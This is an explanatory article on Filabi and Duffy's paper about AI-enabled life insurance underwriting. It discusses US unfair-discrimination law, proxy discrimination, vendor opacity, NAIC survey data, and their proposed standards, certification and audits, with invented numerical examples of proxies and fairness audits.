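# Azish Filabi and Sophia Duffy's paper on AI-enabled life insurance underwriting

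## The article and the insurance law behind it

*AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance*, by Azish Filabi and Sophia Duffy, examines the algorithms that US life insurers use to decide which applicants to accept and what to charge them. It was first published on 4 January 2022 in the Journal of Insurance Regulation, which belongs to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. Filabi and Duffy argue that existing rules against unfair discrimination cannot control how insurers use the many new sources of data available to them. They add that automated systems raise the risk of proxy discrimination, in which a neutral factor stands in for a trait such as race. It also becomes hard to assign responsibility, because many insurers rely on unregulated outside developers and may have no access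 to the logic of the systems they use. Filabi and Duffy propose national standards backed by certification and periodic audits, with enforcement left to the states.

Both authors trained in law and taught at The American College of Financial Services in Pennsylvania. Filabi held a chair in business ethics and directed the College's Maguire Center for Ethics. Duffy, who is also a certified public accountant, was associate professor of business planning. They had already covered much of this ground in their March 2021 white paper, *AI, Ethics and Life Insurance*. They wrote it for executives as much as for regulators, and discussed customers' trust and corporate culture at length before turning to industry-wide standards, certification and audits. The white paper is a separate document, and its figures should not be attributed to the article.

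The description of the article here is based on three shorter texts. The first is the journal's abstract. The second is a summary by The American College of Financial Services with the same title as the article, *AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance* (2021), whose web page is dated about nine months before the article. The third is testimony that Filabi and Duffy gave on 5 March 2022 to the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state legislators that writes model insurance laws. NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2022) record the testimony, and Duffy and Filabi (2022) confirm in *State Insurance Legislators at the Forefront of Regulating AI* that they based it on the article.

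### From application to price

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant and at what price. The applicant fills in a form and agrees to let the insurer consult other records. According to the white paper, insurers by 2021 were using these forms to request access to medical records, court records, credit reports and even social media accounts. The insurer may also ask for blood or other samples. It then either declines the applicant or places them in a risk class, a group of people with similar expected mortality, and offers the premium for that class.

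Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people in one risk class will die within a year, and 4 in every 1,000 in another. A one-year policy that pays $500,000 then costs the insurer $1,000 per person in expected claims in the first class and $2,000 in the second, before expenses. An insurer that puts people in the wrong class loses money on them, and in life insurance it usually cannot correct the mistake. The most common individual policy guarantees its premium, as Sayre (2022) points out in *Life's Not Fair. Is Life Insurance?*, so the insurer sets the price once and keeps it for ten or twenty years, or for the rest of the customer's life. Life insurance is also optional, and a slow application can put customers off. Sayre argues that life underwriting attracts AI because it needs both speed and accuracy.

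To save time, insurers that use accelerated underwriting replace some or all medical tests with data and models for some applicants, and send the rest through the full process. Filabi and Duffy use their own, broader term, AI-enabled underwriting, for any underwriting that uses algorithms to produce the data inputs or make the assessment. The term would cover a company whose staff make every decision by hand if they relied on a score from a vendor's algorithm.

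The most contested inputs are external consumer data, which come from outside the application and medical file. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated which of these data life insurers in the state were using. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), the department found credit information, homeownership, educational attainment, licences, court data, and geographical data such as local rates of mortality, addiction and smoking. Filabi told the legislators that insurers in numerous states had used credit scores and criminal records for years. In her account, the change is that companies gather such records in one place, which lets an algorithm correlate them with one another and with social media or medical data.

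### How many insurers used AI in 2023

Fourteen states put the question to life insurers a year after that testimony, and NAIC staff analysed the answers in *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The states sent the survey to 179 companies in May 2023. They chose insurers with at least $250 million in national life premium in 2021, insurers that had covered at least 10,000 lives with new term policies that year, and some technology start-ups. Sixteen companies were exempt and two did not finish, leaving 161. Of these, 76 were using AI or machine learning somewhere in their business, 8 planned to, 10 were exploring it, and 67 were doing none of these.

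Hilton (2023), in *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*, combined the first three groups into the 58% figure and compared it with 70% for home insurers and 88% for auto insurers in earlier NAIC surveys. Actual users made up 47%, and even that figure depends on a broad definition of AI, since the survey counted generalized linear models, which are regression methods that actuaries used long before anyone considered them AI.

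About 50 companies answered the questions on underwriting. Thirty-three were using, planning or exploring AI to assign risk classes, and 29 had such a system in production. The same number had automated approval or denial in production. The companies listed 48 models for assigning risk classes, 25 built by outside vendors and 23 by the insurers themselves. Filabi and Duffy's concern about outside developers therefore applies to about half of the models, since insurers employ the people who built the rest and can question them.

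NAIC staff found that 41 of 48 companies used third-party medical data in pricing and underwriting. Half used demographic data, 21 used driving records, 20 used credit-based insurance scores and 15 used public records. None used online media for these purposes, although 19 used it in marketing. The authors' testimony and the College's summary both give social media as an example of what may enter an underwriting model, but on this evidence that use was still hypothetical in mid-2023. Most companies also said that they did not tell customers which external data they used and had no process for customers to dispute it.

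These figures are more than three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then. *AI and Life Underwriting in Transition* (Poon-Affat, 2026) gives a more recent picture, though not a count, from a panel of practitioners convened by the Society of Actuaries. It reports that AI is already producing value in life underwriting, but unevenly, and that much depends on the state of a company's data and how well its underwriters can use the tools.

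### What counts as unfair discrimination

Congress left insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Under the Act, a state insurance law prevails over a conflicting federal law unless the federal law relates specifically to insurance, a rule known as reverse preemption. In *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (2014), Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz found only four federal statutes and one regulation that expressly limited discrimination in underwriting, and these concerned health insurance and housing. General civil rights law has not supplied the missing limits. They found one case under the federal statute against racial discrimination in contracts, brought against a life insurer accused of charging Black customers more. A district court in Louisiana sided with the insurer in 2005 because the evidence supported its claim that any difference in premiums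 reflected a difference in risk.

In insurance, "discrimination" can be a neutral word for sorting customers by risk, and the law permits a good deal of it. The main reasons, according to Avraham and colleagues, are that sorting lets insurers match premiums to risks and rewards customers who reduce their own risk. A ban on sorting can also drive people out of the market. Suppose the two classes in the illustration above are equal in size and the law requires one price for both. The insurer needs $1,500 from each customer to cover claims. People in the safer class would be paying $500 more than they cost, and some would leave, which pushes the average cost of those who remain toward $2,000. Economists call this adverse selection. Avraham and colleagues expect it to be especially severe in life insurance, where customers often know their own risks well and the insurer has little power to cancel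 a policy later. There are also fairness arguments against sorting, since people cannot choose their genes or their race, and a factor may correlate with risk without causing it.

State law tries to limit the factors insurers use by prohibiting "unfairly discriminatory" rates. In the white paper, Filabi and Duffy explain that a rate is unfairly discriminatory if it is based on factors unrelated, or only remotely related, to the assessment of risk. An insurer therefore needs actuarial justification for each factor it uses, meaning evidence that the factor is related to actual or reasonably anticipated losses. Avraham and colleagues, who coded the state laws of 2012, found that all but five states had a statute specifically against unfair discrimination in life insurance, and that four of those five had a general one for all insurance.

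Race itself would pass this test, because mortality rates in the United States differ by race. A general ban on unfair discrimination does not appear to stop a life insurer from using race, as Sayre observes, so a statute must name race to prohibit its use.

Only 24% of states and territories prohibit the use of race in life underwriting, according to a table in the white paper. The figures for national origin, religion and gender are 24%, 20% and 2%, and the other 98% expressly permit the use of gender. For the law behind these numbers, Filabi and Duffy drew mainly on earlier work, namely the 2014 study and a 2020 law review article by Daniel Schwarcz, a co-author of that study.

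The figure for race also looks too low. Avraham and colleagues examined five lines of insurance in 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, DC) and found that 12 (24%) banned the use of race in all five. Gale, Logue and colleagues' *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance* (2022) used the same dataset but counted only life insurance bans, and found 17 (33%). By that count, about two thirds of jurisdictions had no outright ban on using race in life insurance in 2012. The white paper's table seems to give the share of states that ban the use of race in every line, but its figure for gender matches life insurance, where Montana was the only exception. Neither count includes later changes, such as Colorado's 2021 law on algorithms and external data.

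### Why insurers leave race out

Life insurers once used race openly. In 1881 Prudential cut benefits by a third on Black adults' low-premium policies but kept charging the same premiums. Other companies followed, and when several states banned the practice, the largest insurers stopped selling to Black customers in those states. Some companies used separate mortality tables for Black and white customers well into the twentieth century. According to Gale and colleagues, the large companies ended explicit race-based pricing between the 1950s and the 1980s, as the mortality gap narrowed and the civil rights movement pressed for change. Old policies remained in force longer, and in 2000 American General agreed to pay $206 million over inflated premiums it was still collecting from Black policyholders.

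By 2022 Gale and colleagues knew of no US life insurer that used race explicitly, and they thought the press would have reported it if one did. Insurers may avoid using race for fear of exposure. Avraham and colleagues suggest that informal social norms deter insurers as a statute would, since pricing by race would risk serious damage to their reputations. Sayre also credits norms more than law. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it leaves unclear why a dozen or more states legislated anyway, which Avraham and colleagues admit puzzles them. Such a norm also depends on somebody noticing the breach, so it works much better against a question about race on an application form than against a model that infers race from other data.

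### The rules on AI before the article

Regulators had begun to respond by the time Filabi and Duffy wrote. In August 2020 the NAIC unanimously adopted principles on AI, based on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The principles make companies accountable for the creation, implementation and impacts of their AI systems, and they mention proxy discrimination. However, they are guidance, and the NAIC did not propose any new regulation with them.

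New York had gone further in January 2019 with a circular letter, a notice in which the regulator tells insurers what existing law requires of them. The letter applies directly to life underwriting. According to Locke Lord (2019), another law firm, an insurer should not use external data, algorithms or predictive models unless it can independently establish that they do not collect or use prohibited criteria and that the resulting underwriting or rating guidelines are not unfairly discriminatory. The white paper explains that the insurer has to verify a vendor's claims itself.

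In an August 2018 legal opinion, which the white paper describes, California's Department of Insurance required insurers to submit the rules inside "proprietary" underwriting algorithms to the Insurance Commissioner. Once submitted, the rules are open to public inspection under state law. The opinion covers only property and casualty insurance, so it did not directly help life insurance applicants, but it showed that a regulator could reject trade secrecy as a reason to withhold an algorithm.

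In the white paper, Filabi and Duffy found both states' measures too narrow. New York left insurers to examine themselves without telling them how. California made the algorithms open to inspection but didn't say what to look for. Their more basic complaint is that actuarial justification requires an insurer to show that a factor is statistically related to risk, but no rule sets out how strong the relation has to be.

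## How an underwriting algorithm can discriminate unnoticed

### From data aggregator to insurer

An insurer that buys a risk score from a vendor is at the end of what Filabi and Duffy call a chain of data ownership, which they described in their NCOIL testimony. Data aggregators collect data on people's purchases and internet searches, and infer other behaviour from it. Algorithm developers use this data to build a model, which the insurer applies to its applicants.

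Filabi thought aggregators and developers were probably best placed to fix problems because they have both knowledge and control. An aggregator can trace a record to its origin and correct it, and a developer can see which inputs a model uses and remove one. The insurer chooses the model and sets the price, but it often cannot see the data or the assumptions behind a score. Financial regulators have limited authority over aggregators and developers, so the company they can hold to account, the insurer, may understand the model least.

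Insurers do have some leverage, because a large customer can refuse to buy a model it cannot examine. New York's 2019 letter encourages this by requiring insurers to verify a vendor's claims. It is less clear how hard it would be to regulate the aggregators directly. When Senator Robert Mills of Louisiana asked whether there were three of them or 300, Filabi had no figure but guessed somewhere in the middle. An NAIC working group has since adopted a definition of "third party" that covers any nongovernmental supplier of data, models or outputs for insurance, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*.

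### Why a refusal is hard to explain

Filabi and Duffy note that applicants who receive an adverse decision have a right to an explanation and can dispute the decision. The complexity of the models and the secrecy of the vendors make these decisions harder to explain and dispute.

An insurer may not understand even a model it built itself. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, point out that an insurer's staff may lack the expertise to understand a model, and that some models are too intricate even for experts. Experts who can see that a factor raises the price may still not know why it predicts deaths. Suppose an insurer tells an applicant that a certain mix of grocery purchases and online subscriptions put her in a worse risk class. Even if this is true, she cannot tell from it what the insurer thinks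 is wrong with her health, or what evidence would change the decision.

An insurer cannot explain a refusal if the vendor keeps its model secret, even if the model is just a short list of points for each factor. Disclosure, which California's 2018 opinion required for property and casualty insurance, solves that problem but does little when nobody can understand the model. In a later presentation, summarised in The American College of Financial Services' *Insights and Highlights* (2024), Filabi and Duffy described secrecy as a layer on top of complexity.

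People in the industry concede much of this. The reinsurer Gen Re, which sells insurance to insurers, acknowledges a lack of transparency in how vendors' models built on external consumer data separate one risk from another. Poon-Affat reports that in July 2026 the Society of Actuaries' panel was still asking whether the industry could combine speed with explainability.

### Mistakes and unequal effects

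Filabi sorted the risks of these systems into category mistakes, process mistakes and social implications.

A category mistake is a wrong label on a piece of data. For example, facial recognition software might mark a non-smoker as a smoker. Because smoking has a large and well-established effect on mortality, the customer may then pay a much higher premium for decades. If the error occurs early in the chain of companies handling the data, it can reach every company further along. Customers who don't know which data the insurer used can't easily catch it.

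A process mistake is a fault in the algorithm's design, such as the use of unlawful or irrelevant data. A developer might accidentally include national origin in a state that prohibits its use. As an example of irrelevant data, Filabi suggested membership of a Facebook group for African American breast cancer survivors, and asked whether it was relevant to mortality. It probably is, because cancer survivors are on average more likely to die early. The stronger objection is that membership reveals people's medical history, and perhaps their race, without anyone asking them.

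Social implications arise when the data are accurate and lawful but the results are unequal. The white paper's example is criminal history, which may correlate closely with life expectancy but also reflect the high rate of incarceration among Black Americans. The Center for Economic Justice (2020), a consumer advocacy group, objected to an insurance score that the credit bureau TransUnion built from court records, including dismissed charges. It cited a federal investigation in Ferguson, Missouri, where Black residents made up 67% of the population and 93% of people arrested between 2012 and 2014. Such records may describe arrests correctly and still be a poor measure of behavior, so it is not always clear whether an input is inaccurate or unfair.

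Filabi told the legislators that "bias" was not a good way to frame the problem in insurance, and that she and Duffy preferred to talk about mistakes and risk management. She did not explain the choice at length, but it has practical advantages. Sorting people is an insurer's business, so an accusation of bias can turn into an argument about whether insurers should sort at all. A mistake happens at a particular point in the chain, and somebody there can correct it. However, "mistake" doesn't describe social implications well, because in those cases every company may have done its job correctly.

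### Proxy discrimination and disparate impact

A neutral factor that stands in for race is a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition the white paper quotes, offer a way to distinguish a proxy from a factor that is merely more common in one group. The abstract of Filabi and Duffy's article does not explain how to do this.

Filabi and Duffy start with disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The practice becomes proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the company at least partly because of that disparate impact. In their main example, a life insurer's AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants. These variants greatly increase the risk of some cancers, and members are more likely than other people to have a family history of those cancers. Membership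 predicts deaths because it carries genetic information, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetics.

The same practice may also raise prices for Black applicants, but Prince and Schwarcz regard this effect as disparate impact alone, since race does not explain why membership predicts deaths. An analyst can check whether a protected characteristic explains the prediction by adding it to the model. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the model included applicants' genetic risk. If the model included race instead, membership would still predict them, provided that measurable factors such as income and access to healthcare account for racial differences in life expectancy.

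Proxy discrimination used to be mostly deliberate. In redlining, banks and insurers refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, often to avoid Black customers. Prince and Schwarcz argue that with AI it can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train a model to predict an outcome, and training favours any combination of data that improves the prediction. Suppose the law bars an insurer from using tests for Huntington's disease, which a single gene causes. A powerful enough model will give weight to whatever partly reveals the gene, such as visits to a support group's website.

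Prince and Schwarcz consider this outcome virtually inevitable when a forbidden trait contains predictive information that the other data cannot supply more directly. Inferring race improves a model's predictions less if the model already includes blood pressure, smoking and income. How serious the problem is in life insurance therefore depends on how much of the racial gap in mortality an insurer's other data can explain. Filabi and Duffy did not give the legislators an estimate of this.

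People in the debate use the term "proxy discrimination" inconsistently. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gave state legislators the two-part definition, with a diagram linking Facebook "likes" to mortality through race. But in the College's summary of Filabi and Duffy's work, proxy discrimination occurs whenever a neutral factor disproportionately affects a protected class, which is the usual meaning of disparate impact. The Center for Economic Justice also equated the two in 2020.

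### An invented example

The numbers in this example are fictitious. Groups A and B have 10,000 members each, and insurers do not know who belongs to which group. In one year, 2 in every 1,000 members of A and 3 in every 1,000 members of B die. A certain shopping pattern appears in 20% of A and 60% of B. Within each group, people with the pattern die at the same rate as people without it.

| | People with the pattern | Deaths | People without the pattern | Deaths |
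|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 16 |
| Group B | 6,000 | 18 | 4,000 | 12 |
| Both groups | 8,000 | 22 | 12,000 | 28 |
| Deaths per 1,000, both groups | | 2.75 | | 2.33 |

The insurer sees only the combined figures. People with the pattern die at a rate of 2.75 per 1,000 and everyone else at 2.33, so the pattern seems to raise mortality by about 18%. The factor therefore appears actuarially justified. For a one-year policy of $500,000, expected claims are $1,375 for each person with the pattern and about $1,167 for each person without it.

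Yet the pattern contains no information about a person's health beyond what their group membership already indicates. It predicts deaths only because a person who shops this way is three times as likely to belong to B as to A. If the insurer prices by expected claims, a member of A with the pattern pays about $208 more than a member of A without it, even though their risk is the same. Members of B pay $83 more on average than members of A, although the insurer never asked about group membership.

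Adding group membership to the model exposes the proxy, because the pattern's effect then falls to zero. The Center for Economic Justice gave regulators a similar demonstration with a factor that corresponded perfectly to being Black. It suggested that developers include race while building a model, so that the weights on other factors reflect only what those factors predict independently of race, and then leave race out when they use the model. But Filabi and Duffy point out in the white paper that life insurers no longer collect data on race. Without those data or a reliable estimate of them, an insurer cannot run the test and may never learn that it is using a proxy.

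Factors used in practice are rarely pure proxies. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes how the Federal Trade Commission tested the credit-based scores that auto insurers use. The scores predicted claims even among people of the same race. Controlling for race, ethnicity and income reduced the scores' effect but did not eliminate it, so only part of their predictive power came from these characteristics.

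### Reviewing factors and banning discrimination

States have tried to control underwriting by deciding which factors insurers may use. Duffy told the legislators that this approach cannot keep up with thousands of new factors, with more added every day. Prince and Schwarcz add that banning obvious proxies only leads models to rely on less obvious ones. Several harmless-looking factors can also combine to form a proxy, which a regulator who examines them one at a time will miss.

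Factor review can work if the law prohibits every factor that a regulator has not approved. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers may vary their prices only by family size, area, age and smoking. California's Proposition 103 limits auto insurers to a driver's record, mileage and experience, plus any factors the insurance commissioner adds. Prince and Schwarcz consider this one of the most effective ways to prevent proxy discrimination, but it would make AI almost useless for pricing. They also note that both laws cover insurance that people had to buy, or that legislators meant them to buy. Life insurance is voluntary, so a short list of factors would carry a greater risk of adverse selection. Factor review is therefore feasible in life insurance, but it would probably have serious drawbacks.

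Duffy objected that a blanket prohibition on unfair discrimination would catch the direct use of protected characteristics but miss those that a system infers. Even a regulator who knew everything about the shopping pattern in the invented example would have no grounds to forbid it, because the pattern has an actuarial justification, and Prince and Schwarcz read a general ban as requiring nothing more. According to the College's summary of Filabi and Duffy's work, many states already prohibit proxy discrimination. The Center for Economic Justice reported that most regulators believed they had the power to stop it but had never set regulatory standards for doing so. A general ban could reach the shopping pattern only if it covered unintentional proxies and came with a method for finding them.

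### How predictive must a factor be?

Because existing standards set no threshold for a factor's effectiveness, each insurer's justification for using one will be unique, according to the College's summary.

In the invented example, the difference between 22 deaths among 8,000 people and 28 among 12,000 could easily be chance. A difference in rates of this size would need about 240,000 people, followed for a year, to reach the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. Filabi and Duffy complain that no rule establishes whether an insurer must meet that standard, or whether a statistically significant 18% increase in mortality is large enough to matter.

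Some rules set a standard in words. Proposition 103 requires any additional factor to have a "substantial relationship to the risk of loss", and under an NAIC handbook, examiners who suspect a proxy should ask whether the factor is "demonstrably related" to that risk. Both phrases leave much to judgement, and Proposition 103 does not apply to life insurance. Filabi and Duffy are therefore right that a measurable threshold is missing.

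A threshold would remove weak factors, including some weak proxies, but strong proxies would still pass. If the shopping pattern matched membership of group B perfectly, it would appear to raise mortality by 50% instead of 18%, and the insurer could more easily justify using it.

### The case against the proxy concept

Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, has repeatedly questioned whether insurance regulation needs the idea of proxy discrimination. In July 2020 an NAIC task force was debating a draft principle that AI users should "proactively avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes". Ommen supported North Dakota's alternative wording. Hilton (2020), in *State Insurance Regulators Tangle Again On 'Proxy Discrimination'*, reports that he cited hypertension, which is linked to race but also to smoking. Ommen expected premiums to correlate with race too, but he argued that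 premiums do not cause the underlying disparities and that regulators should address the causes.

Life insurers also preferred the North Dakota wording. Paul Graham of the American Council of Life Insurers said that AI made underwriting faster and less invasive, and that insurers would work to prevent decisions that the law already prohibited. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice replied that insurers could avoid proxy discrimination and still use hypertension to the extent that it predicted the outcome, but not to the extent that it was correlated with a protected class.

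Birnbaum's argument is stronger. High blood pressure shortens lives in every racial group, so it would still predict deaths in a model that included race, whereas the shopping pattern would not. Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination excludes medically relevant factors that a test of unequal outcomes alone would flag. Ommen's worry is more justified when people use the term for any unequal outcome, as the Center for Economic Justice itself did that year.

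The NAIC kept the term in the principles it adopted the following month, but the dispute continued. At a meeting in August 2024, Ommen asked why regulators needed the concept if they were deciding whether disparate impact was a problem. He added that it had different meanings in employment and in credit. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, answered that almost every other area of financial regulation used such a test, and asked why insurance should be an exception. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance* records the exchange. Kochenburger's answer supports disparate impact analysis but does not explain why regulators need a separate concept of proxies. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance*, Ommen (2024) nonetheless reminded Iowa's insurers that decisions they make with AI must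 comply with existing rules on unfair discrimination.

Another disagreement concerns intent. At the same meeting, Robert Gordon, who represented property and casualty insurers, used the example of auto insurers in California that charge young drivers more, which disproportionately affects Hispanic people. He called this unlawful proxy discrimination if the insurer chose age to discriminate against them, but lawful if it chose age because age predicts accidents. Chibanda notes that NCOIL's 2021 draft definition also required intent. Under such a definition, the insurer in the invented example has done nothing wrong, because it does not know what the shopping pattern stands for. The discrimination would be harder to call unintentional if the insurer tested the model, found the proxy and kept using it, so a rule that depends on intent can give insurers a reason not to test.

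Chibanda, an actuary, observes that actuarial models establish correlation, not cause, and that randomised trials, the best way to establish cause, would be impractical in property and casualty insurance. The same is true of life insurance, since nobody can assign people at random to smoke or live in poverty. She also asks whether a rule against unintentional proxies would cover only factors that match a protected class perfectly or also those that partly correlate with one, and whether insurers would have to remove every such factor.

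Gen Re defends risk-based pricing as crucial to a voluntary market in which customers choose how much cover to buy. But it also reports that the European Union's ban on pricing by gender, in force since the end of 2012, did not significantly change what customers bought. An insurance market can evidently work without at least one strongly predictive factor. Removing only the part of a factor's predictive power that comes from race might cost insurers less than losing gender did, but someone would first have to measure that part.

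## The proposed standards, certification and audits

Filabi and Duffy propose that the developer or the insurer certify that an algorithm meets national standards before the insurer starts using it. An independent auditor would then compare the algorithm's results with those standards once it was in use.

### The standards

The proposed standards cover the accuracy of data, its significance for mortality, and outcomes for different groups of applicants. Filabi and Duffy meant them to address the mistakes and social implications they had identified. Filabi told NCOIL that regulators could use the standards as questions for the industry, and she did not suggest any numerical limits.

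To illustrate accuracy, she described a person whose card records show large purchases of cigarettes or alcohol. The records may be correct, but the person may be buying for somebody else. In the white paper, Filabi and Duffy also asked whether the data are subject to systemic or institutional bias, as criminal records might be.

The standard for significance would be a sliding scale. Filabi suggested giving data about smoking itself more weight than data from which an algorithm infers smoking. Suppose smokers die at twice the rate of non-smokers, and 70% of people who regularly buy cigarettes by card are smokers. Buyers then die at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, so the purchases strongly predict mortality. But three in ten buyers do not smoke, and an insurer that prices by purchases would charge them 70% more than their expected claims justify. A standard that required only a minimum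 level of predictive power would not prevent this.

Under the firmer rule in the College's summary of Filabi and Duffy's work, an input is acceptable if it has a causal link to the risk, and any other input must meet an agreed threshold of actuarial significance and accuracy. The shopping pattern in the earlier invented example would have to meet the threshold, because shopping habits do not cause death. The exemption for causal inputs could still admit many variables. Poverty probably shortens lives, so a developer could argue that a measure of poverty belongs in the model however closely it tracks race.

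Target outcomes would be figures such as the share of each demographic group that receives an offer and the share that accepts one. Of the proposed standards, target outcomes are the most likely to detect a strong proxy.

### Certification and audits

Certification would cover how a company built and chose its algorithm. Filabi said it should consider how the company controls, tests and selects its models. Duffy added that the company would attest that it had chosen an accurate model in line with best practices and actuarial standards. Both thought a vendor or insurer could carry out the certification itself.

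An audit would look back at whether the algorithm had worked as its designers intended. Filabi and Duffy wanted an independent third party to conduct it, partly because one organization that audits many insurers could compare them. The auditor would examine the algorithm's outputs, so a vendor could keep the algorithm itself secret.

An auditor can check outcomes without seeing the inputs a company keeps secret. But if one group receives fewer offers, the auditor cannot tell from the offers alone whether the data were accurate or which input produced the gap. Unless the auditor could also see the inputs, the main evidence that the company meets the standards on accuracy and significance would be its own certificate.

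### Who would do what

Filabi and Duffy's accounts of the framework assign some of the work differently.

| | White paper (March 2021) | College's summary | Article's abstract (January 2022) | Testimony (March 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standards | Regulators, with industry bodies and outside experts in ethical software | NAIC, with industry | Self-regulatory organization, with the NAIC | Industry and regulators together |
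| Certification | Developer | Developer, under a self-regulatory body | Self-regulatory organization oversees it | Vendor or insurer certifies itself |
| Audits | An independent organization, possibly alongside the insurer | Self-regulatory body oversees them | Self-regulatory organization oversees them | An independent body with data from many insurers |

A self-regulatory organization is an industry body that sets or oversees rules for its members under public authority. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US stockbrokers. In their abstract, Filabi and Duffy envision such a body for insurance algorithms but leave enforcement to the states. According to the College's summary, legal mandates would require companies to adopt the standards. The NAIC cannot pass laws, so each state would have to enact its own mandate, and insurers could still face fifty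 versions of the national standards.

Duffy told the legislators that the auditor should be neither a regulatory agency nor a purely industry-facing company. It is unclear whether she meant the self-regulatory organization itself or a separate auditor under its supervision. An industry body that helped write the standards and then audited its own members would be less independent than an outside firm.

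A self-regulatory organization has authority over its members, so vendors that develop algorithms would have to join it or accept its rules through their contracts with insurers. The white paper suggested model clauses for these contracts and external audits to check that vendors complied.

Filabi and Duffy's view of audits became firmer over the year. In the white paper, they allowed for internal audits, external audits or both, although they already thought an independent organization would be more credible. In 2022, Filabi said that insurers and designers were not necessarily in the best position to audit themselves. In the white paper, the two also aimed to settle the standards before AI-enabled underwriting became widespread. Insurers were already using it in 2023, according to the NAIC's survey.

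### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor examines a life insurer's decisions on 1,000 applicants from group C and 1,000 from group D. The insurer offered its standard rate to 80% of C and 68% of D. If the standards allow a gap of up to 5 percentage points, the insurer fails, because the gap is 12 points. If the standards instead use the four-fifths test from US employment law, the insurer passes, because D's offer rate is 85% of C's and the test requires at least 80%.

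Neither limit is always stricter. If 10% of C and 6% of D qualified for the insurer's cheapest rate, the gap would be only 4 points but the ratio would be 0.60. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts the people who qualify or those who miss out. In the original figures, 32% of D and 20% of C miss out on the standard rate, so members of D are 1.6 times as likely to miss out, which is hard to see from the 0.85 ratio of the shares who qualify.

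Chance can also affect the result. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) propose that a company should pass only if the whole confidence interval for the gap, the range of values compatible with the sample, is within the limit. The company fails if the whole interval is outside the limit, and otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information". With 1,000 applicants per group, the 90% interval runs from about 9 to 15 points for the gap and from 0.81 to 0.89 for the ratio, so the results above still hold. With 100 per group, the intervals are about 2 to 22 points and 0.74 to 0.98, and the auditor could not reach a verdict on either test. A small insurer might not have enough applicants from some groups for a useful audit.

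These figures are not adjusted for health, which insurers may legally consider. The table divides the same 2,000 applicants by health in two ways.

| | Applicants in good health | Standard-rate offers | Other applicants | Standard-rate offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If D is less healthy: group C | 750 | 675 (90%) | 250 | 125 (50%) |
| If D is less healthy: group D | 450 | 405 (90%) | 550 | 275 (50%) |
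| If D is healthier: group C | 500 | 450 (90%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
| If D is healthier: group D | 900 | 630 (70%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

If D is less healthy, the insurer treats applicants of equal health identically. The 12-point gap disappears after adjustment, and the insurer passes both tests. If D is healthier, its members are 20 points behind in each health category, and the ratios are 0.78 and 0.71. The insurer then fails both tests, including the one it passed before.

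The list of factors for which an auditor may adjust is therefore as important as the limit. Adjusting for blood pressure is easy to justify, but adjusting for a proxy would hide the gap that the proxy caused. Huang and Hooker recommend fixing the list, the limits and the method before anyone examines the data, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

### Self-certification

Filabi and Duffy criticize New York for letting insurers examine themselves. The same criticism applies to their own certification proposal, because developers have an interest in certifying their own products. They respond that companies would certify their work against shared standards and an outsider would later check the results.

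In life insurance, however, the audit may come too late. An insurer that fails an audit after a year has already sold policies with premiums fixed for decades. It could reduce the premiums it set too high, but some of the applicants it wrongly declined will have gone without cover. A trial audit on past applications before launch would catch some of these problems. Serious penalties for false certificates would also help prevent them, but under the proposal the states would have to impose those penalties.

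### Auditing without data on race

An auditor could not compare offers by race without data on race, which life insurers no longer collect. Sayre notes that the law may forbid collecting it, citing a 1964 circular letter in New York.

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which estimates a person's race from their names and address. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then four to one, a probability of 80%. First names adjust the odds in the same way. The calculation assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue because relatives live near one another.

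*Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) found that BIFSG correctly identified 61.6% of Black borrowers in one sample, and that an improved version identified 76.6%. According to Carlton Fields' *NAIC Still Juggling Multiple AI and Machine Learning Initiatives*, an NAIC working group heard a presentation on the method's limits from a presenter whose own race the method had inferred incorrectly.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that errors like these make each inferred group a mixture of people from several true groups, which tends to make the groups look more alike. In the invented audit, suppose that 30% of the people labelled C belong to D and 30% of those labelled D belong to C. If the errors are unrelated to the insurer's decisions, the offer rates appear to be 76.4% and 71.6%. The measured gap is then 4.8 points, so an insurer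 with a true gap of 12 points passes the 5-point test.

In practice, the errors are often related to the decisions, because the method's accuracy varies with a neighbourhood's racial makeup and income. Xin and colleagues compared inferred race with self-reported race for North Carolina voters and found that using inferred race could shrink or enlarge the measured gaps in auto premiums. The problem also affects yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to make an offer. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which errors in inferred race distorted measured gaps in loan approvals by up to 43%.

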